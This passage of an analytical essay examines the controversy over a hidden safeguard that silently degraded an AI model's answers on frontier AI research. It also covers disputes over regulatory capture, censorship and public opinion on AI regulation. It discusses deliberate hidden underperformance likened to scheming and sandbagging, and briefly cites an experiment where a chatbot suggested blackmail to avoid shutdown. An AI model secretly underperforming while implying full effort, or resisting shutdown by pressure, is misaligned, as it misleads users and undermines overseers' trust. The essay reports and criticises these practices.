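The second row describes a better model, which makes fewer ordinary mistakes, so a poor answer from it is more suspicious. The third row uses Anthropic's estimate for its traffic as a whole, and the fourth uses the rough figure of 30% for an affected organisation with average traffic. Suspicion would be almost baseless for most customers but usually correct for a few. A researcher who doesn't know which kind of customer they are can't tell which row applies.

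The example is also too simple, because Anthropic said that Claude would still respond helpfully to flagged requests. Some steered answers would presumably have been mediocre or even good, so users would also doubt answers that look acceptable. People doubted Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% as well. Mowshowitz saw many confident claims on Twitter that the true rate must be much higher, and no outsider had the data to refute them.

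### Errors that users cannot report

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* attributes much of the improvement in Anthropic's filters over the previous couple of years to complaints about visible false positives. If the safeguard is hidden, the company loses that feedback and much of the pressure to act on it. The post adds that a hidden safeguard could gradually grow in scope. Users might notice that the model had become worse at their work, but they could not tell whether the safeguard had expanded or the model's quality had declined in general.

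The argument about pressure is stronger than the one about information. A company can have its own staff check a sample of flagged requests, and Fable 5's 30-day data retention policy would have made this easier. The staff would still miss things a user could explain. A request for help with a training pipeline may look the same whether it comes from a rival company or from a student with a small model. But a company that finds such errors itself can decide not to fix them, because the people affected don't know they have anything to complain about.

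### Safety researchers who need the tool

The safeguard also caused problems for the people whose work it was meant to support. Nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents, according to the same post. Much of their work involves training language models or studying the models' internal computations, which is close to what Anthropic called frontier LLM development. During the first day, the writer spoke to many friends in safety research, who were very hesitant to use Fable 5. Almost none could tell whether their projects would trigger the safeguard.

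The hesitation came from one person's friends within a day of the launch, so it is weak evidence of how much research the policy would have delayed. They could also have kept using Opus 4.8. Still, Anthropic had said the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of coding work, and people who knew the subject well could not tell whether their own work was part of that majority.

Lambert had the same difficulty in his own field. He builds open models because he believes that people outside a few companies need to understand the technology for it to stay safe, and he wrote on Interconnects that he could not trust the best model in the world to help. After the reversal, he still disliked the restriction but found it "simple enough" to test Fable 5 on his work and see whether the restriction applied. That supports the critics' narrower claim that researchers can plan around a visible restriction.

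### A model that hides its underperformance

One of the main fears in AI safety is scheming, where a model appears to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing its own. Researchers test for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, partly because a scheming model might do it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* observes that Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard active would look the same to a user as a scheming model. Lambert went further on Interconnects and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned AI".

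The comparison to a scheming model accurately describes the user's position but not the cause. The post acknowledges that Anthropic, rather than a fault in the model's own aims, made the model work against the user. A scheming model is dangerous largely because its developers may be unable to detect or correct it, whereas Anthropic knew what its safeguard did and could switch it off. The safeguard could still interfere with research on real scheming, because an outside tester who found Fable 5 underperforming on AI research would not know whether the model or the company was responsible.

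Anthropic's own rules are harder to reconcile with the policy. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company trains Claude to have. A passage quoted in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to decline all or part of a task and to keep its reasons private, but not to deliver deliberately inferior work "while implying that this is the best it can do". An open refusal would have complied with this passage even without an explanation, but the hidden safeguard was designed to produce roughly the result that the passage prohibits.

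One could reply that the constitution governs what Claude chooses to do, and Claude did not choose this. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* treats this gap as the main problem. A company can train a model to be honest or impartial, then alter its answers while it is running whenever a classifier detects a certain subject or kind of user. It might make the model favour one government, for example, or treat members of one political party differently. Governments could also press companies to do this, as they have pressed social media platforms to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

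These examples are hypothetical, and companies had the technical means before June. But the case showed that a leading company was willing to use those means on paying customers for a purpose it considered good. Published promises about a model's character are therefore less reassuring unless they also cover the rest of the system.

Mowshowitz thinks some of the outrage was selective. He argues that every AI company inhibits certain outputs, such as sexual or violent material, in ways users cannot see, and that often the company itself doesn't know everything its training has suppressed. In his view, the dispute is about degree. That is true of training in general, but a person who asks for a violent scene and gets a tame one can see the difference. A researcher who gets inefficient training code may need days to discover that anything is wrong, and longer to find out why.

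*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that Fable 5, when asked about the policy, rated silent degradation as worse than refusal but called a narrow and publicly announced version defensible. The model had searched the web, so its answer may partly repeat articles already published on the controversy. Anthropic's revised system card reports that Mythos 5 prefers the visible version of the safeguard but still expresses some concerns. Neither model's answer is strong evidence about whether the policy was right, since companies train models to value openness with users.

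### The cost to the word "safety"

Lambert thought presenting the policy as safety made it worse. Anthropic had listed several areas of safety and then used a different, misleading method in one of them, which he thought cast doubt on the others. In his second essay, he predicted a "permanent degradation in user trust" and argued that this would make AI less safe, because people without clear information about how a system works will not learn to use it safely.

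Mowshowitz agreed that the policy had damaged trust but considered the matter mostly solved once Anthropic reversed it. He argued that releasing very capable models safely will require new kinds of restriction, and that companies will sometimes go too far. If the public treats a mistake that a company corrects in two days as unforgivable, getting safety right becomes much harder. The sabotage accusations of November suggest that at least some users had not forgiven Anthropic, but they do not show that those users thought less of safety researchers elsewhere.

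People worried that product restrictions could discredit AI safety research several years before Fable 5. When image generators such as DALL-E were new, an essay posted on two forums popular with AI safety researchers called their content filters "safety theater". The essay argued that companies blocked harmless requests mainly to protect themselves from liability, then called the result safety. It predicted that as companies did this more, people would increasingly dismiss everyone who used the word, including researchers worried about human extinction. Programmers who worked on open models might then refuse to cooperate with the field or even oppose it.

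The essay's evidence was a handful of hostile Twitter posts. One commenter objected that none had reached 1,000 likes, and that it would be easy to find more posts on the other side. Another pointed out that people working on catastrophic risk and those working on bias had been in conflict long before these filters existed. The essay therefore showed that some people had begun to associate AI safety with censorship, but not how many, or whether the filters were the reason.

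The essay's advice also fits awkwardly with the later case. It suggested that companies admit when a restriction exists to protect them from lawsuits. But it also recommended using training to prevent unwanted output where possible, because people resent a restriction less when they don't run into an explicit refusal. One critic described this as advice on getting censorship past people without their noticing. The critic preferred blatant restrictions because they at least let users trust that nothing else is going on.

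The reaction in June supports the critic, since the safeguard users could not see angered AI researchers far more than the ones that kept interrupting them. But openness did not end the suspicion. Anthropic's later limit on Fable 5.2 combined training with an open announcement, and the sabotage accusations still came within weeks.

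## The charge that safety is a cover for control

Some critics say users who distrust the word "safety" aren't confused. They think companies use it to protect a lead over competitors, or that activists use it to control what chatbots may say. Some people in the safety field make a milder complaint about their colleagues. All of these critics make claims about what someone did and why they did it. Outsiders can often check the actions, but usually not the motives.

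### Rules and safeguards that protect a lead

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a company rather than the public. His post on X, quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025), called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Sacks was answering a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. Clark found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

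On this theory, warnings about AI frighten legislators into regulating it. Complying costs every company money, but the expense matters little to a large one. If the rules cost $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and about 0.015% for one that earns $65 billion, which was Anthropic's reported annual rate in August 2026. The smaller developer may give up, leaving the company that issued the warnings with one fewer competitor.

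A week after Sacks's post, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue under $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption and had tens of thousands of startups as customers. Sacks's remark about a "frenzy" also attributes a lot of influence to one company. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, so support for state regulation extended well beyond Anthropic.

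Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes federal rules that would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Four hypothetical developers illustrate how these thresholds would apply.

| Developer | Training operations | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Covered? |
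|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A startup that adapts other companies' models** | 10²² | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| **A small lab with one very large model** | 2 × 10²⁵ | $100 million | $600 million | No |
| **A well-funded newcomer with nothing on sale** | 5 × 10²⁵ | None | $1.5 billion | Yes |
| **An established leader** | 10²⁶ | $30 billion | $15 billion | Yes |

These thresholds address most of the charge about startups. They give less protection to a well-funded newcomer, the kind of rival a market leader has most reason to fear. Such a company would have to pay for testing, outside evaluation and a risk report every six months before it had sold anything. But at $10 million a year, these requirements would take less than 1% of its research budget.

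Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving his White House post. In Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, he compares a federal AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers, and predicts long queues of models awaiting approval while China goes ahead. Anthropic's June text did not require developers to wait for an official's permission. One option in it would let an agency fine a developer or block its next models if the developer skipped an evaluation or the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. But by July, Quartz (2026) reported, Amodei was calling for mandatory tests before release, which could well produce a queue.

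The August argument began with a rumour that the investor Gavin Baker repeated on a podcast. He said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Baker's account is second-hand, and a spokeswoman called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". In his own post, which dealt with regulation, Amodei called it "a false choice" to say that AI must either be concentrated in a few hands by regulation or spread widely without it.

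Kahn defends regulation with the example of San Francisco, where more than 3,000 restaurants compete despite food safety rules that big chains find easier to follow. The comparison is weak because opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars. Amodei himself thinks AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it needs. If he is right, a few companies would lead the field with or without regulation, and it would be hard to tell how much of their dominance the rules had caused.

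The release of Fable 5 gave critics something more concrete to cite than a lobbying position. Lambert described it on Interconnects as a mixture of reasonable safety policies and "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Some developers were already suspicious of Anthropic, and Goldman reported that they had complained earlier in the year that the company quietly changed Claude Code and made it worse. Even *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks, repeated the suspicion that Anthropic simply did not want its models to help competitors.

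The timing was awkward too. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory third-party testing on 10 June, the day Anthropic apologised for the hidden safeguard. In it, he welcomed other AI companies coming round to positions Anthropic had held for years. Their agreement makes it less likely that the proposals favour Anthropic alone, but the proposals could still favour the leading companies as a group.

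Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the technology business, makes a version of the charge that does not assume bad faith. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he argues that Anthropic sincerely believes it is the only company to take superintelligence seriously enough, and that this belief leads it to excuse decisions that also suit its business. He calls the fit between its mission and its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". An AI company needs direct contact with users and data from their work, because it makes little lasting profit if customers can easily swap its model for another. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all user data for 30 days, even on business plans for which it had promised to keep none. It said it needed the data to catch jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards, and would not train on it. Thompson expects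 that it eventually will, and that it will again cite safety as the reason.

The data policy is documented, but the training is Thompson's forecast. Some of Anthropic's other decisions fit his theory badly. The company refuses to sell to firms under Chinese control, which Amodei says costs it significant revenue. It also clashed with the Department of War, a customer, over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Thompson takes that dispute as a sign that Anthropic wants the final say over how anyone uses AI. With this addition, his theory can explain almost any policy, because he can attribute profitable ones to commercial interest and expensive ones to a desire for control.

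If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it had made little progress by June. Two days after Amodei's essay, the export-control order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, although it formally applied only to foreign nationals. Anthropic understood the reason to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, and complained that the order gave no specific details. The episode is better evidence about Anthropic's influence than about its intentions, because the company could have tried to capture its regulators and failed.

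The accusers have interests too. Sacks and Baker are investors. Meta planned to spend $65 million on politics in 2026, according to Platformer. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto that treated AI safety as a question of who holds power rather than whether people can control the systems. On the other side, the investor Reid Hoffman called Anthropic "one of the good guys" in a post that mentioned his firm's stake in the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Nearly everyone in this dispute has a financial interest, which is a good reason to check their arguments.

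### California's SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoenas

The biggest AI companies and the safety nonprofits wanted different laws in California, which is evidence against the charge that safety rules are mainly a tool of those companies. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires certain developers of advanced models to publish a framework for managing risk, issue a report with each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Nolan writes that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to back it.

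While California's AI safety bill was under negotiation, OpenAI asked the governor's office to count a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the EU's code of practice. Goldman (2025) describes the request in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, the nonprofit in the title, argued that the change might have exempted OpenAI from the law's main requirements. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had never opposed the bill and had only submitted comments "for harmonization with other standards", The Decoder reported.

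In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home as he and his wife sat down to dinner and served him with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on behalf of OpenAI. The company was in a lawsuit with Elon Musk over its change from a nonprofit structure, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded a watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

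Kwon answered that subpoenas are standard in litigation and that OpenAI wanted to know whether its commercial competitors were working with Encode. Encode replied that Musk did not fund it, and handed over nothing. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that saying so might put his career at risk.

OpenAI was in effect making the commercial charge itself, this time against nonprofits. It suspected that people who talked about safety were fronting for a rival, although it had offered little evidence. OpenAI did issue the subpoenas, and Calvin says they covered SB 53. He infers that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics. His inference is reasonable, because a state bill on safety reporting had no obvious bearing on a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure, but lawyers also ask for more than they need out of habit.

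The nonprofits kept up the pressure after the law took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI cited proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to assess how well a model can work alone over long periods. Calvin thought OpenAI had failed to follow its published plan and was now pretending the plan was ambiguous.

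These disputes make it hard to treat safety advocates as agents of the industry, but they don't clear Anthropic, which was on the advocates' side. Economists use the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for coalitions in which sincere reformers and self-interested businesses support the same rule, after the two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. SB 53 could have been such a case. If it was, the advocates' sincerity would not be evidence of the company's, and the law could still be a good one even if the company profited from it.

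### Safety as censorship

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also blamed the nonprofits. In October 2025 he attacked an "AI safety industrial complex", accused its members of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California, and said the safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left. People who share that view worry that those who define harmful output will suppress opinions they dislike. Conservatives had already accused social media moderators of doing this.

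The best-known example is from February 2024, when Google's chatbot Gemini drew Vikings, popes and America's founders as people of historically implausible races or sexes. Google suspended Gemini's ability to draw people and said its attempt to show a range of people had gone wrong. Google had not told users about that aim, so this was covert steering. It embarrassed the company because this time the result was easy to see.

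President Trump cited images like these, without naming the model, in a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. To be neutral, a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

The order is milder than its title suggests. It covers federal purchases, allows exceptions for national security systems, and says the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. Its neutrality principle is partly a rule against covert steering, since developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. A company can show that it is open about such judgements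 by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

The order also does not mention AI safety. It shows that the administration objected to political slant in chatbots, not that it considered research on dangerous models a form of censorship. Sacks partly linked the two complaints when he accused Anthropic of producing "woke AI", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Amodei responded by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which had found Claude less politically biased than models from most other major providers. Anthropic chose which studies to cite, but a conservative institute had no evident reason to favor the company.

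Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, thought the order itself would control speech. The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that neutrality is unworkable and that AI companies would end up "changing their speech to meet the political requirements of the moment". A company that wants to keep its federal contracts might remove more than the order requires, especially because a vendor that loses its contract for noncompliance must pay for taking the model out of service.

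In 2026 a partisan newsletter, The Dossier, made the censorship charge directly against safety nonprofits. Its article *Astroturf and EA Dollars* attacks Humans First, a group that holds town halls and campaigns for AI legislation. The article alleges that two employees of the Center for AI Safety set up the group without publicizing that they worked at the Center. It also alleges that the Center has received more than $12 million from the philanthropy of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz is a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has long funded work on AI risk. According to the article, Humans First then recruited an associate of the Trump ally Steve Bannon to make the cause look conservative.

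Anyone can check claims about incorporation and grants, and hidden backers would be a fair ground for complaint. The censorship claim has much less evidence behind it. The article quotes no proposal by Humans First to restrict political speech, and infers the group's aims from its funding. The safety proposals that companies and legislators were debating address other matters. Anthropic's framework, for example, covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make those dangers worse.

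Still, AI safety does cover some of what chatbots say, at least under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend, which includes work on biased output and content filters. Someone who remembers Gemini's Vikings therefore has some reason to ask which kind of safety an "AI safety" bill is about. Other people's distrust of the word comes from outside AI. One reader of The Dossier's article commented that gun owners had learned to be wary of "safety" because they saw it as a disguise for gun control. Better behaviour by AI companies probably wouldn't remove that suspicion, since they didn't cause it.

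### Complaints from inside the field

People who worry about AI risk also accuse companies of safetywashing, but the accusation is hard to prove because the same work can serve both safety and profit. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had followed debates about human extinction for about fifteen years, argued in 2024 that no technical advance is safe in itself. A method that makes a model do what its user intends also makes it a better coding assistant, and the user may be building something dangerous. Tools for studying a model's internal computations help developers understand what they are building, and so build it faster. Critch concluded that progress on safety almost always speeds up AI development.

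If so, commercial benefit cannot be the test of safetywashing, because nearly all safety research would fail it. A better test is whether the work reduces harm in the way its label implies. For the June safeguard, that would mean finding out whether weaker answers slowed any reckless developer, but the policy lasted about two days. One critic of Critch's argument said that if the greatest danger is that people cannot get an AI to do what they mean, research on obedience reduces risk on balance, even when companies profit from it and some users misuse it.

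Critch also warned about "conflationary alliances", coalitions that are easier to assemble because their members don't notice that they mean different things by the same word. One person may care about extinction, another about protecting servers from hackers, and a third about keeping a company's chatbot polite, and all three can support "AI safety". Each then lends their reputation to projects they would never have chosen themselves. When one of those projects angers the public, members who never supported it will find it hard to distance themselves from it.

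His evidence is thousands of hours of conversation, which nobody else can examine. The blurring may also be unintentional. A commenter on his essay observed that people who work on any kind of safety in AI will naturally call their field AI safety. Members of a broad coalition can also be aware of their differences. Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the Progressive Democrats of America all signed a "Pro-Human AI Declaration" that The Dossier presents as part of the same scheme, and they almost certainly knew that they disagreed on other issues.

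In 2024 Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the AI safety community meets so much hostility because it is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that increase its power, whatever its members' motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, favours like-minded people for jobs and grants, and tries to keep some research and models from being released. Ngo thought it did this more than most advocacy groups because its members feel great urgency and judge actions mainly by their results.

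Outsiders who resist a proposal often ignore the stated reasons for it and look at who would gain power. Ngo considers this a useful habit because people find justifications after the fact. Jeremy Howard applied the same test when he objected that the Fable 5 safeguard would increase the imbalance of power, and his objection would stand even if Anthropic's explanation were entirely sincere.

By the same reasoning, the resistance is poor evidence that safety is a pretext, because people would have objected to Anthropic gaining power whether or not the safeguard was necessary. Ngo's comparison with other advocacy groups is also based on impression, not measurement. He accepts that anyone who wants to get things done has to pursue some power, and that large companies also pursue it strongly.

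He advised the field to work more on its legitimacy, for instance by informing the public or designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also thought it should worry less about whether officials already share its concerns and more about whether they are competent. He warned that people who believe it is their job to ensure a good outcome will try to control anyone who might spoil it, and that this will probably backfire. One commenter drew the opposite lesson and suggested that safety advocates get better at winning power struggles, which would not have reassured readers who already think safety is a cover for control.

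## The view that public anger at AI companies helps safety

Some safety advocates see anger at AI companies as an opportunity, because angry voters can push legislators to regulate the companies and angry customers can stop paying them. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by Transformer in April 2026, argues that the field spent years trying to persuade executives and officials in private and left the public debate to industry lobbyists and populists. It also argues that customers, workers, investors and voters have the most leverage over a large company, so the field needs them as allies, even if they are angry about jobs or a nearby data centre and have never thought about extinction. Transformer's main funder is Dustin Moskovitz's philanthropy, which has also supported many safety groups.

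John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns about extinction risk, told Transformer that the aim should be to "make unsafe AI bad for business". Alex McCoy, then at the advocacy group Humans First, described worries about jobs and surveillance as symptoms and said the disease was a small set of investors and executives who are accountable to nobody.

The outrage over Claude Fable 5 only partly fits this view. A company that secretly weakens its product is a good example of unaccountable power. But the researchers who complained wanted fewer restrictions on a model, while most voters want more restrictions on companies. A law requiring companies to disclose such changes might please both groups, but one requiring stronger safeguards on AI research would probably anger the researchers again.

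### What Americans want and how much they care

Majorities in both parties want more regulation of AI. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 adults in October 2026, in which daily users of AI wanted more regulation almost as often as everyone else. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which about eight in ten said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control. Of the findings in these polls, this one is the closest to a central concern of safety research.

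Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that only 12% wanted less regulation. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in a 2025 Gallup survey, a large majority would keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development. But 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

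| Position | Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI is developing too quickly** | Labow | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| **The government does too little to regulate AI** | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| **There should be more regulation of AI** | Navigator Research | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| **Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if development slows** | Vigers and Lall | 80% | 88% | 79% |

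The general pattern matters more than the exact percentages. When the University of Pennsylvania asked nearly the same question as the California researchers, 65% said the government had done too little, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*. That is 11 points lower, but still a clear majority. A Fox News poll in May 2026 found that 77% of registered voters considered AI regulation extremely or very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

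People who want AI regulated don't necessarily trust the government to do it well. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

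In two surveys, people preferred independent experts to AI companies. Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, and 48% included experts outside government and industry, while 21% included AI companies. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, and 37% wanted each company to do so. This is encouraging for academics and nonprofits, provided the public sees them as independent, but less so for safety teams inside companies.

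Attitudes toward AI have worsened since 2025, though less dramatically than the politics. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% think AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier but about the same as in 2023 (40%). The share of adults under 30 who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year.

The Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, less than three weeks after Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguard. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% in June 2025. The margin of error was 1.8 points, so there is no sign that the episode changed national opinion about AI. Such a change was very unlikely, since only 6% of adults in Pew's February survey said they ever used Claude.

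Far fewer people treat AI as a leading issue than want more regulation of it. In December 2025, 7% of Navigator Research's respondents put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. By October 2026 the figure had risen to 21%, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living. Since 66% wanted more regulation, at least 45% must have wanted it without putting AI in their top five.

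The November 2026 midterm elections produced a similar contrast. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, who said AI ranked last among voters' reasons for their choice, at 1%. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both findings could be right if Cygnal asked for one main reason and CBS allowed several. A data centre next door is also a more tangible issue than AI in general. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

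None of these surveys asked whether people distinguish safety research from restrictions on a product. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to keep, and its question combined AI safety with data security. Someone who agreed might have been thinking of tests for bioweapons knowledge, a privacy law, or a filter on what chatbots say. The most common choice in Navigator Research's list of worries, at 44%, also combined different issues: cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons, and AI threatening humanity. Existential risk came last when the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, asked about it separately.

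A survey could settle the question fairly easily. It could describe a company secretly weakening a chatbot and a nonprofit testing a new model for dangerous abilities, then ask whether people support each and whether they think the same people are responsible for both.

### Attempts to build a wider public

Public anger is not enough to create a movement. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), the research group Social Change Lab listed grievances as one of five factors that decide whether a movement catches on, and described protests about AI as scattered and local. Safety groups have since tried to supply some of what was missing, starting with building an audience.

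The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California for people who already make online videos. Its roughly one dozen fellows included former climate activists and a creator who had covered romance novels. During the programme, 60% of their output had to be about AI's effects on society, including workplace automation as well as catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

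Established creators can reach far more people than safety groups do. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, had drawn just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration brought 1.6 million. But view counts don't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Hank Green, whose science channel carried a ControlAI sponsorship, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us".

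Some of the methods could also harm the field's reputation. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, released one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid a shutdown. It flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and it then reached 10 million views. The murder detail came from Anthropic's research paper, but Spartz also praised stories of disaster for evoking "the most primal caveman emotion". Safety advocates who criticise chatbots for exploiting users' feelings will find that hard to defend.

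Humans First tried to organise people in person. The Center for AI Safety incubated it and gave it a loan, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. It began as a nonpartisan group with separate coalitions for the left and the right. In March 2026 about 75 people, from Trump supporters to progressive environmentalists, met in a Manhattan church hall to discuss who controls AI. The group's main campaign asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and their investors.

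Humans First stayed cross-party for about a month after that meeting. In April it became a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally before the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner that left and right use different language and work in different ways (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Accusations that the group was a front also seem to have played a large part in the change, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The left-wing coalition began to form its own organisation. Joe Allen, the conservative writer who had helped found Humans First, left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan.

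In May the new group published a letter in which more than 60 Trump supporters asked the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, a demand many safety researchers would recognise. The group then turned to data centres. At a protest in New Jersey that summer, none of the participants who spoke to Transformer seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. They had come to stop a building project, and the group gave them a way to do it.

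Other groups still work across party lines. *Announcing Humans in Control* introduces an organisation founded in January 2026 that wants to make AI safeguards a significant issue in the 2028 election. The organisation ultimately wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were due to appear together at a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026). A joint appearance is easier than a joint organisation because the speakers don't have to agree on staff, donors or the next campaign.

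### Where the anger goes

The people campaigners hope to recruit are often angry about something broader than AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, said in the webinar Mills covered that voters felt "the world was spinning faster" and that they were losing control of it, rather than being upset about any one thing AI had done. Participants in Cygnal's focus groups called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether the buildings would help companies spy on them. Voters in this mood may support useful limits on AI companies, but they may equally turn against anyone who seems to belong to the industry.

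The anger has also turned violent. Early on 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, which he was allegedly trying to break into. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The suspect had written online about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. Within 48 hours police arrested two more people, reportedly unconnected to him, over shots fired at the house. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that nobody was hurt in either attack.

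PauseAI and many of Altman's critics in the safety field condemned the attack and all forms of violence and intimidation. On Instagram and Reddit, however, people joked about the attack, and one asked where to contribute to a bail fund. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers", a common insult for people who warn of catastrophe.

A few comments cannot show how many people approved of the attack, but they suggest that those who did had different motives from the suspect. He had apparently adopted the AI safety field's arguments about extinction, while people online were cheering an attack on a billionaire. Both the attack and the approval can hurt safety advocates, because opponents can blame their warnings for radicalising one man and associate the advocates with a crowd that may never have read those warnings.

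Transformer argues that organising would make violence less likely because it gives frustrated people something useful to do. It points out that decades of warnings about climate change have not led to a wave of attacks on oil executives. The comparison is reasonable, but it cannot show that organising prevented such attacks. Anger about data centres is also not always peaceful. jasmi.news reports that in the same month, an Indiana councilman who had approved a data centre woke to 13 gunshots at his home and a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

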